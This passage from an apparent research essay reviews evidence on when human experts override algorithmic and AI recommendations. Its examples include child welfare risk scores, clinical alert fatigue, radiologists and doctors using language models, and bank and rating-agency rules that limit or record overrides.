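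The researchers then examined how staff responded to miscalculated scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all reports marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked by mistake. Staff investigated about the same share of the reports that should have had the mark whatever score they saw, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

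Investigators' findings suggest these were good decisions. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of the underrated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

Errors in the risk score had little effect on staff decisions in Allegheny County, which protected children whose scores were too low. Moody's ratings also changed little when the company corrected its coding error, but that left the ratings too high.

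### Whether staff noticed

De-Arteaga and colleagues point to the other information staff had. These workers could hear the allegation, and the county's records still showed the correct family history. Many had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed.

The workers could have done all this without noticing that a score was wrong. Even a worker who never looked at the score would make decisions that matched the correct scores better than the faulty ones, if the call and the records pointed to the same risks. The researchers suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that the workers did not detect it.

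A longer paper with the same main title, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), supports this less flattering explanation. It uses a slightly different sample and accounts for the type of allegation and the individual call worker. The tool changed decisions mainly through the mandatory mark. The score itself had little effect, except perhaps when it was high. Wrong scores may have rarely misled staff partly because staff paid little attention to the scores.

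Staff were more easily misled by errors in the mark. When the fault removed a mark that a report should have had, the odds of an investigation fell by about 20%, other things being equal. For example, if staff would investigate 77% of such reports with the mark, they would investigate about 73% without it. A mistaken mark seems to have doubled the odds of an investigation, but this estimate is very imprecise. The researchers describe the pattern as a slight automation bias.

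The fault also didn't affect reports at random. Staff investigated underrated reports more often than correctly scored reports with the same true score, so they weren't merely correcting the low scores. Once investigated, the underrated reports had almost three times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. These families were apparently in more trouble than even the correct score indicated, so staff may have been reacting to something obvious in the call or the file.

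### The dispute over racial disparities

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff's decisions with those that would have resulted from using the tool alone. After the county sent corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in an *Extended Analysis*. Relying on the tool alone would have led to investigations of 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

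Staff narrowed the gap partly by discounting old records. GroupLens (2022), a research group, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

The comparison is not quite fair to the tool, because the county would have investigated about 59% of these children under the rule that stands in for it, while staff investigated 47%. But this probably doesn't explain the difference, because the gap would still have been 11.7 points if the county had investigated only the children in the mandatory group, about 27% of the total.

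The evidence is less clear on whether the overrides made decisions more accurate. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right more often than staff by 4.5 points, but with the corrected data, staff were ahead by 2 points. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither result could settle the question.

In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call the comparison "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. They compared decisions before and after the tool's launch, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Reports involving Black children had been about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving white children, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool.

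Their objection matters for a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool. But finding out what overrides contribute requires imagining decisions without them, as Cheng and colleagues did. The two findings are compatible. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest reduction among high-risk reports, for which the tool recommends an investigation by default. The default may have led staff to treat high-risk families more alike, while overrides kept the overall gap smaller than the tool alone would have produced.

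Both findings are open to doubt. In the extended analysis, the gap was already 7.8 points before the launch, so staff may have kept to their old pattern. Fogliato and colleagues, whose data end in 2017, found no clear change in disparities after the launch.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran an experiment in a large Colorado county to test whether giving staff a score helps children. Teams of about five people there discuss each report and decide whether to investigate. A similar tool scored the likelihood that a child would be removed from home on a scale of 1 to 20, based mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. It did not use the current allegation.

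Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned the households of 4,681 children to two groups. Teams could see the score for one group but not for the other, and a household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again. Teams did not have to consult the score, but their notes show that they did in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

The researchers then followed the children through statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit, such as those for injuries or exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. Access to the score reduced this index by 0.05 standard deviations. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

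The evidence is encouraging but not overwhelming. If the tool had no effect, a difference in the index this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. For injuries alone, the figure is about 7%. The researchers registered the six measures in advance, but not how they would combine them. The study is also part of a research programme led by two of the Allegheny tool's developers.

Staff achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had the score, and they investigated high-scoring children hardly more often than low-scoring ones. This can be reasonable, because the current allegation often matters more than family history. Child protection had also investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children within the past year, so another visit might have added little.

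With the score available, staff chose different children to investigate. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%, and the children staff decided not to investigate later came to less harm. The teams' notes also mentioned siblings and custody more often, and used more words such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where staff expressed uncertainty in their notes. But Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number at all reminded staff to consider the family's past.

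The score seems to have improved decisions even though a higher score did not make an investigation more likely, so measuring pass-through would not detect this influence.

The trial also gives a reason to be cautious about mandatory investigations. When staff could not see the score, children who scored 20 but were not investigated later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule requiring staff to investigate them might have helped. When staff could see the score, the figure was only 0.1, apparently because they had already found most of the children whom such a rule would have caught.

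Staff elsewhere also seem to use scores selectively. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and noticed extreme ones, but seldom changed a decision to match. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and lacked context. The transcripts alone can't show whether the caseworkers were right.

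### Redesigns and withdrawals

Allegheny County replaced the first version in late 2018. Vaithianathan and colleagues explain that the new version dropped the model that predicted further reports, partly because high scores could reflect custody disputes in which relatives kept calling. It also took account of the type of allegation. It recommended an investigation by default if the score was above 17 and a child was 16 or younger, which applied to 24% of reports. Supervisors could still override the recommendation, but had to justify doing so in writing.

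For these reports, call workers now see a high-risk notice instead of a number. The county says supervisors regularly override the default. But it also cites interviews in which some call workers said they felt pressure to follow the tool. Others reran it with slightly different data to work out how it calculated scores, which nobody had explained well enough. The loan officers at the European bank also reran their model with different data, but they did it to get applicants approved.

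Some other places have dropped their tools. Illinois stopped using one in December 2017, after it had rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury while failing to flag children who did die, according to Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), an advocacy newsletter. Oregon withdrew its tool in 2022, soon after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny County's tool. California abandoned one during development because it overlooked real dangers and risked worsening racial bias, according to NCCPR (2022), an advocacy group that opposes such tools. Los Angeles, however, decided in late 2024 to make a newer model permanent.

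The federal government is investigating these tools while also funding new tests of them. The first part of the newsletter's series (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026) reports that an inquiry into whether the Allegheny tool discriminates against disabled people had been open since 2022 and had published no findings by July 2026. In the same year, the Department of Health and Human Services offered $6 million for states, territories and tribes to test predictive tools in child welfare.

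### Errors that staff could not have caught

Allegheny's staff were well placed to avoid being misled by the miscalculated scores. The correct family history was still in the county's records, and the call gave them information that the tool did not use. They could override even a mandatory mark if a supervisor agreed. Unlike the rating agencies and the loan officers, they had no obvious financial interest in a particular answer.

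Some of these advantages may not last. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that less experienced call workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without it. As the senior staff leave, fewer people will have practised making these decisions without the score.

The fault was also a fairly easy test for staff. It erased facts that they could find elsewhere, and the families it affected seem to have had serious problems. Because it replaced real values with zeros, it probably produced few scores that were much too high, so it provides little evidence about whether staff would resist false alarms.

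Subtler errors could affect both the tool and the staff. If a family has just moved from another state, its history may be missing from both the score and the county's records. Or suppose the model rates every parent who has used mental health services two points too high. A score of 14 instead of 12 would not look wrong in any single case. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that call workers did not learn what happened to families after their decisions, so they would not discover the pattern from experience either. Finding it would require comparing scores with outcomes for thousands of families.

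## Doctors with diagnostic algorithms and language models

Wrong risk scores seldom misled Allegheny's hotline staff, perhaps because the staff paid little attention to the scores. Doctors treat drug-safety alerts similarly. When a doctor orders a medicine electronically, software checks it against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines, and shows an alert if it finds a problem. The doctor can override the alert.

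### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Doctors override most of these alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital had overridden 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts, and reports that override rates have stayed high for 20 years.

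Many of these overrides were sensible. Across the studies in the review, expert assessors judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and between 0% and 95% for overrides of interaction alerts. Assessors in the same study usually agreed with one another, so the wide range probably comes from differences in the alert systems and in the standards for judging overrides.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant alerts. Doctors still overrode 60% of 24,849 drug interaction alerts. Assessors examined 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most often and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 overrides put patients at greater risk of harm, such as sharp falls in blood pressure or damage to the heart.

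Doctors can have a high share of appropriate overrides without reading the alerts. If 5 alerts in 100 point to a real danger, a doctor who dismisses all 100 unread will make 95 appropriate overrides and miss all 5 dangers. A better test is whether the alerts doctors accept are more often important than the ones they dismiss.

Researchers call the likely cause alert fatigue, in which doctors respond less to a type of alert the more they see it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients. At that rate, ordering ten medicines for a patient would produce about 32 alerts, which would take eight minutes to read at 15 seconds each. Across all departments, doctors overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. Assessors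 reviewed a small sample and found that allergy alerts were among those doctors most often dismissed wrongly, although an allergic reaction can kill.

Fatigue may also spread from one type of alert to another, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. This makes sense, because a doctor has to start reading an alert to find out whether it is useful. The same review reports that doctors at two large medical centres overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Fatigue or a growing number of poor alerts could explain the increase.

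By contrast, radiologists at one American hospital system came to override their software less often. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them as the hospitals introduced software that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the flagged clots at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have begun to check it less carefully. Patients' death rates did not change, but they are too crude a measure to show which explanation is correct. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others rejected almost none.

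Doctors seem to learn to dismiss software that is usually irrelevant and to agree with software that is usually right. Both habits save time, but they can lead doctors to dismiss the first kind when it is right and accept the second kind's occasional mistakes.

### How radiologists weigh a prediction

Even doctors who consider each prediction carefully can combine it badly with their own judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The radiologists estimated the probability of each possible abnormality and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared their answers with the average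 opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI, which used only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists' average error fell by 4% when they also had the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to its own, but did not make those estimates more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI gave an abnormality a probability near zero and worsened when it gave an intermediate probability.

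To explain this, the researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. They worked with log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a probability *p*, because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. The radiologists' final estimates were roughly

0.26 × (the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × (their own log-odds),

where the AI's evidence is the difference between the log-odds of its prediction and those of the abnormality's overall frequency. On this scale, the AI's pass-through was therefore only about a quarter for a given reading by the radiologist.

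The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had read. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way towards a better estimate still improves.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality. The AI detects a faint shadow and gives a probability of 30%. The radiologist sees the same shadow, but the patient's history explains it, so she puts the probability at 5%. The AI's prediction adds no information she lacks, so she should keep her estimate. If she treats it as new evidence, she counts the shadow twice, and the estimated weights give log-odds of 0.26 × 1.35 + 0.88 × (−2.94) = −2.24, or a probability of nearly 10%. The researchers estimate that treating the two readings as independent pointed radiologists in the wrong direction in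 22.5% of assessments.

A hospital could avoid this mistake by giving each case either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, it did better alone than radiologists did with its help. When it was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, but they did worse if they saw its prediction.

The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on how bad it is to miss an abnormality. The researchers assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient. If a missed abnormality costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case, but missing most serious diseases would cost more than that. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The hospital would then make fewer costly errors than if radiologists read everything,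 and would save $4.90 per patient in radiologists' time. Most cases would involve no override, because either the AI would decide alone or a radiologist would decide without seeing its prediction.

This arrangement has not been tested in a working hospital. The researchers acknowledge that radiologists may read cases differently if they know they receive only those that are difficult for the AI. The benchmark is also a panel's opinion, because many chest abnormalities have no definitive test. The argument for separating radiologists from the AI depends on the mistakes they make when combining its predictions with their own evidence. If they learned to combine the two correctly, they should see the AI's prediction in every case they read.

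### Deliberately wrong advice

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average, but in other experiments doctors followed bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

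Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received altered ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If all the harm occurred in the three altered cases, scores in those cases were about 28 points lower. Doctors' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with altered ones.

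Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and does not show how the doctors would have done without advice. Real models also don't normally get half of the cases wrong. Fewer errors would do less harm in total, but doctors might then trust the model more and catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how AI advice changed pathologists' estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, the pathologists followed advice that moved their estimate across an important threshold. These changes corrected 29 errors and replaced 38 correct answers with wrong ones. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

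Doctors are more likely to accept wrong advice if it seems to have evidence behind it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors in dermatology a language model that cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors first answered each question alone, then judged whether the sources supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer.

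When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been harder. But the results suggest that asking a model to cite its sources is not enough to protect doctors from its errors. Explanations may not be enough either. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made doctors less accurate even when the AI showed visually what it had relied on.

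Warning doctors about individual recommendations may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from three other language models' assessments. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. However, they could see from the rating which advice to doubt, so the trial does not show that they became better at finding errors themselves.

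### Trials with language models

Early results with language models were disappointing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work with their usual resources, either with or without GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

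In a later trial by the same group, 92 doctors said how they would treat patients as well as what was wrong with them. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the doctors scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 and spent about two minutes longer on each case.

More recent trials have found clearer benefits. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians used a version of GPT designed for collaboration. The clinician and the model each assessed the case independently, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85%, and those who gave their own first averaged 82%, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. The model alone scored 90%. The differences between the two orders, and between the clinicians with the model and the model alone, were small enough to be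 due to chance.

In the dermatology study, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The published counts imply that the model's answer was right in about 87.5% of these decisions, so the doctors would have been more accurate if they had always accepted it.

| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
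|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | about 87.5% |

In the 2024 trial, using the model closed only about a tenth of the gap between the doctors' scores and the model's. In the two later trials, it closed between half and three quarters of the gap. The trials used different tasks and scores, so these results do not measure progress, but they suggest that the design of the collaboration matters. The form of the advice can matter too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, neither a model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses clearly helped.

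*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) provides the best evidence on why doctors fall short of the model. In April 2026 the researchers gave 101 American doctors cases adapted from general practitioners' real questions to specialists. Each doctor wrote some treatment plans without AI, some with GPT-5.4, and some with any resource they liked. The researchers scored the plans against specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions. Plans lost points for including harmful actions and for leaving out useful ones, with larger deductions for more serious errors.

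Doctors with access to AI did better than those without it, but worse than the leading models alone. When they used GPT-5.4 at all, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added every recommendation it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own answers.

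The doctors therefore contributed something useful, and their errors differed from the model's. But adding every recommendation may look better in this study than it would in a clinic. The specialists rated only medical harm, not cost, so an extra test that did the patient little harm would hardly have counted against a plan.

The doctors in this trial lost points mainly by ignoring good advice, while those in Pakistan lost them by accepting bad advice. Telling doctors to trust AI more would help with the first problem but worsen the second. Doctors need to be able to tell which recommendations are wrong, and trusting the model more or less overall does not help them do that.

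Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in medicine and other fields, that compared people, AI and the two together. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the combinations on average did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were largest in tasks that involved making a decision. A hospital that would otherwise rely on doctors alone should therefore expect adding AI to improve results, while one that could safely use the AI alone might do worse by involving a doctor.

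A later meta-analysis, summarised in *AI Consilium*, also found that doctors using language models did better on average than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied, and studies with disappointing results may not have been published.

### Why better models leave less room for overrides

By the earlier condition for a helpful override, a doctor needs a stronger reason to override a better model. Suppose that there are two possible diagnoses and the model is right in a share *a* of cases. A doctor then learns a fact that is *L* times as likely to be present when the model is wrong as when it is right. Given this fact, the odds that the model is right are *a*/(1 − *a*) divided by *L*. Overriding the model makes a correct diagnosis more likely only if

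*L* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

*L* must be greater than 4 if the model is right 80% of the time, and greater than 19 if it is right 95% of the time.

A doctor's opinion can count as such a fact. If the doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated to the model's, they are four times as likely to disagree with the model when it is wrong as when it is right. If the model is right 95% of the time, it is still right in about 83% of disagreements (odds of 19 to 4), so the doctor should not override it on opinion alone. But a doctor who discovers that the scan belongs to another patient has a reason as good as Meehl's broken leg, and should override almost any model.

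Some models have already reached this level on narrow tasks. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. Overriding such a model without any sign that the case is unusual would require an *L* of about 43. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the model's error in only 12 observations. When errors are this rare, automation bias does little total damage, even if doctors are no better at spotting them.

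These thresholds use the model's average accuracy. A model that is 95% accurate overall may be right only 60% of the time when its reported confidence is low, and in those cases *L* only has to exceed 1.5. A doctor may also depart from the most likely diagnosis for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If a blood clot could kill the patient, ordering another test is sensible even if the model is probably right that there is no clot.

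Some of the information that doctors have and models lack could be given to the models. The AI in the radiology experiment lacked clinical histories because privacy rules and practical difficulties made them hard to collect for training. Language models can read such histories as text. As hospitals supply more of them, the information that only the doctor has will increasingly have to come from examining the patient or asking what the patient wants.

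### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on software may become worse at working without it, which would make their overrides less reliable. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of 19 Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. Their hospitals had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in colonoscopies done without the AI, the detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards.

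A fall of six points would matter to patients because doctors who find more adenomas prevent more cancers. But the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use the AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after its removal. They measured how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3%. After allowing for differences between the doctors, the researchers found no clear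 improvement in the inexperienced group from before the AI to after its removal, so the AI seems to have helped these doctors without teaching them much.

The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. Its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. It also included few doctors, and three of the seven inexperienced ones performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

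The effect may also depend on when a doctor first uses the software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six doctors. Hospitals could gather stronger evidence by switching the software off for a random selection of examinations and tracking each doctor's detection rate over several years.

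## Rules that limit or record overrides, and whether they work

Banks face some of the most detailed rules on overriding a model. With its supervisor's permission, a bank may use its own ratings of borrowers to calculate how much capital it must hold against their loans. A better rating usually means less capital, so both the bank and the loan officer can gain from an override that raises the rating.

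The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards that national regulators turn into law. Its framework requires banks to monitor every case in which human judgement overrode a model's rating, excluded a variable or altered an input. Banks must also name the people who may approve overrides and track the performance of overridden ratings separately.

Article 172 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Regulation imposes similar duties, and also requires banks to analyse, for each person responsible, how the overridden loans performed. Under the European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines, a bank should record the size, reason and date of each override and who made and approved it. It should also set a maximum override rate for each model, and check whether the ratings predict default better before or after the overrides.

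Banks do not usually publish these records, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the rules have improved ratings. But evidence from other settings is relevant to most of the individual requirements.

### Written reasons and second approval

Requiring a written reason discourages experts from overriding on a whim and gives a reviewer something to check. It also takes time, and experts can learn which wording will be accepted. Kentucky required judges to give a reason for setting money bail against the state's recommendation, but "flight risk" was enough. More than half of the reform's early effect disappeared within five years. The state introduced the recommendation and the required reason together, so the case doesn't show what either did alone. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews laws on human oversight and lists written justification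 and supervisor approval among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

The European guidelines recommend a fixed list of reasons for overrides where possible. Suppose a bank's officers have improved 1,000 ratings because of "strong management" and another 1,000 because of "support from a parent company". If the first group defaults as often as the model originally predicted and the second defaults less, the bank can stop accepting the first reason. It could hardly make this comparison if every officer explained each override in their own words. But the list will become less informative if officers start choosing whichever reason the bank still accepts.

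Requiring a second person's approval prevents one expert from overriding the model alone, but it delays the decision. In Allegheny County, a call worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report the tool had marked as mandatory, yet staff still dismissed about a third of these reports. The investigators' findings suggest that staff often used this discretion well.

Adding approvers does not help if they all want the same answer. Every member of Moody's European committee could vote on the bonds affected by the coding error, and the committee left the ratings too high. The Basel framework deals with this by requiring someone who does not directly benefit from the loan to complete or approve the rating. At a rating agency, a second signature from a colleague who depends on the same clients would be a weak check.

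### Limits on size and direction

A bank following the European guidelines must limit how far an override can lower the model's estimate of risk, but should not limit how far one can raise it. This is milder than banning lenient overrides.

A ban on lenient overrides helps against a strong bias but does harm against a mild one, as the earlier committee example shows. The committee knows which pools need two points more credit enhancement than the model gives and which need two points less, but it sets every requirement 1.5 points too low. If it may only raise the model's requirement, it adds half a point for the pools that need more and leaves the others unchanged. The mean squared error is then 3.125, compared with 2.25 under free override. If the committee's bias is three points, it never wants to raise a requirement, so the error is 4, the same as the model's, compared with 9 under free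 override.

If the committee may subtract up to two points but add as many as it likes, it makes the same decisions as with a two-point limit in both directions, because it never wants to add more than half a point. The errors are therefore again 1.125 for the mild bias and 4.5 for the strong one. Removing the upper limit does not increase the errors in this example, and it lets an officer who discovers that a borrower has committed fraud cut the rating as far as necessary.

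A rule that limits overrides in only one direction works only if experts are unlikely to abuse their discretion in the other. A bail judge who fears blame for releasing people has a reason to be too strict, so unlimited discretion to be stricter than the algorithm would leave the more likely abuse unchecked.

A limit on the size of overrides also needs some control over the inputs. The loan officers at the European bank could not override the cut-off by even one notch, so they changed the figures entered for customers' debts and expenses. If a bank records inputs and outputs, it can look for overrides that cluster exactly at the limit and for repeated entries just below it.

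### What the hiring study says about limiting discretion

A direct test of a limit on overrides would compare the same experts with and without the limit. Hoffman, Kahn and Li's study of 15 firms comes fairly close. The managers who most often passed over applicants with better test results hired people who left their jobs sooner, and the researchers suggest that firms could hire better by restricting such exceptions.

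They also had some evidence of how rejected candidates would have done, which usually nobody can observe. Managers sometimes hired a passed-over applicant later, and these workers tended to stay longer than the lower-rated applicants whom the managers had preferred. The later hires may not be typical of everyone passed over.

These results don't show what would happen if a firm banned exceptions. A ban would also block good exceptions, and managers might respond by reporting that the best-rated applicants were unavailable. The jobs were low-skilled, so a short test could capture much of what mattered, but it might capture less about a candidate for a senior post. The study gives a firm better grounds for questioning the managers who overrule the test most often than for ending every manager's discretion.

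### Judging before seeing the model, and separating owners from users

Recording an expert's judgement before they see the model's answer makes it harder for them to copy the model without thinking, and shows whether they had anything to add. Once they know the answer, they can hardly say what they would have thought without it. Green cites experiments in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved the combined result. The medical evidence is less clear, since clinicians in the trial described in *From Tool to Teammate* did no better if they gave their own opinion before seeing the model's.

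The record may be more useful for measurement than for the decision. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' study first answered each question alone, so the researchers could count how many wrong answers the model helped to correct and how many right ones the doctors abandoned. A hospital that stores only final diagnoses cannot make this count. However, the method adds a step to every case, and it would not restrain a rating committee that already knows the bank wants 15%, because its members could write down 15% before looking at the model.

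Putting a separate unit in charge of a model is meant to control how it is tuned and redesigned, which happens before any override. European law requires banks to give responsibility for their rating systems to a unit independent of the staff who grant loans. The comparison of S&P's two departments supports the idea, since the surveillance staff, who had no clients to win, produced the more accurate figures.

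Separation can also leave nobody responsible for the whole, as it did at Moody's, where mathematicians, analysts and committees divided the work. An independent unit still belongs to a company that may want lower capital requirements or more clients. Supervisors therefore have reason to examine a bank's model themselves.

### Scoring overrides against outcomes

Meehl proposed checking how often an expert's exceptions turned out to be right, and European banks now have something close to a legal duty to do this. But one person's record may be too short to be informative.

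Suppose an officer moves 100 borrowers from a grade with a 4% default rate to one with a 2% rate. About two should default if the upgrades are justified, and about four if they are worthless. But worthless upgrades would still have roughly a one in four chance of producing no more than two defaults. With 1,000 upgrades, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, which are easy to tell apart. A bank can collect that many by pooling overrides across officers or years, though it then learns more about a type of override than about an individual officer.

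To test whether upgrades are justified, a bank must also compare upgraded borrowers with those who had the same original rating and kept it. The upgraded borrowers should default less often. If they merely default less often than the bank's average customer, officers may only be upgrading borrowers who were already safe. Overrides that lead to a refusal are harder to judge, because nobody sees whether the rejected applicant would have repaid.

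Scores change behaviour only if someone acts on them, as the Chinese lender did when it started counting loan quality in its officers' evaluations.

### Sovereign ratings as a test of disclosure

Outsiders can judge overrides for themselves if they can see both the model's result and the final decision. Moody's makes this possible for government ratings by publishing its scorecard. The scorecard combines about two dozen figures, such as growth, inflation and debt, into scores for economic strength, institutional strength, fiscal strength and exposure to sudden events. Analysts can adjust these scores for qualitative reasons. The scorecard then produces a range of three notches, and the rating committee may choose a rating outside it.

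In *An Analysis of the Degree, Changes and Source of Moody's Judgement* (2018), Lennkh and Moshammer recalculated Moody's scorecard for 74 countries from 2003 to 2016, using public data and leaving out the analysts' adjustments. They define judgement as the gap between this result and the actual rating. Lennkh had moved to Scope, a competing rating agency, by the time the paper appeared.

Moody's rated Latin American and African governments two to three notches below the recalculated scorecard on average, and rated those of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States one to two notches above it. Countries with an income per person below $20,000 got lower ratings than their figures implied, and those above $30,000 got higher ones. The scorecard already includes income, so Moody's either thought the scorecard gave income too little weight or counted income twice.

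For 2012 to 2016, the researchers compared the ratings with Moody's own published scores as well as with the scores they had recalculated, which let them separate the committee's judgement from adjustments inside the scorecard.

| Region | Rating compared with recalculated scorecard (notches) | Rating compared with Moody's published scores (notches) |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America | −2.7 | +0.1 |
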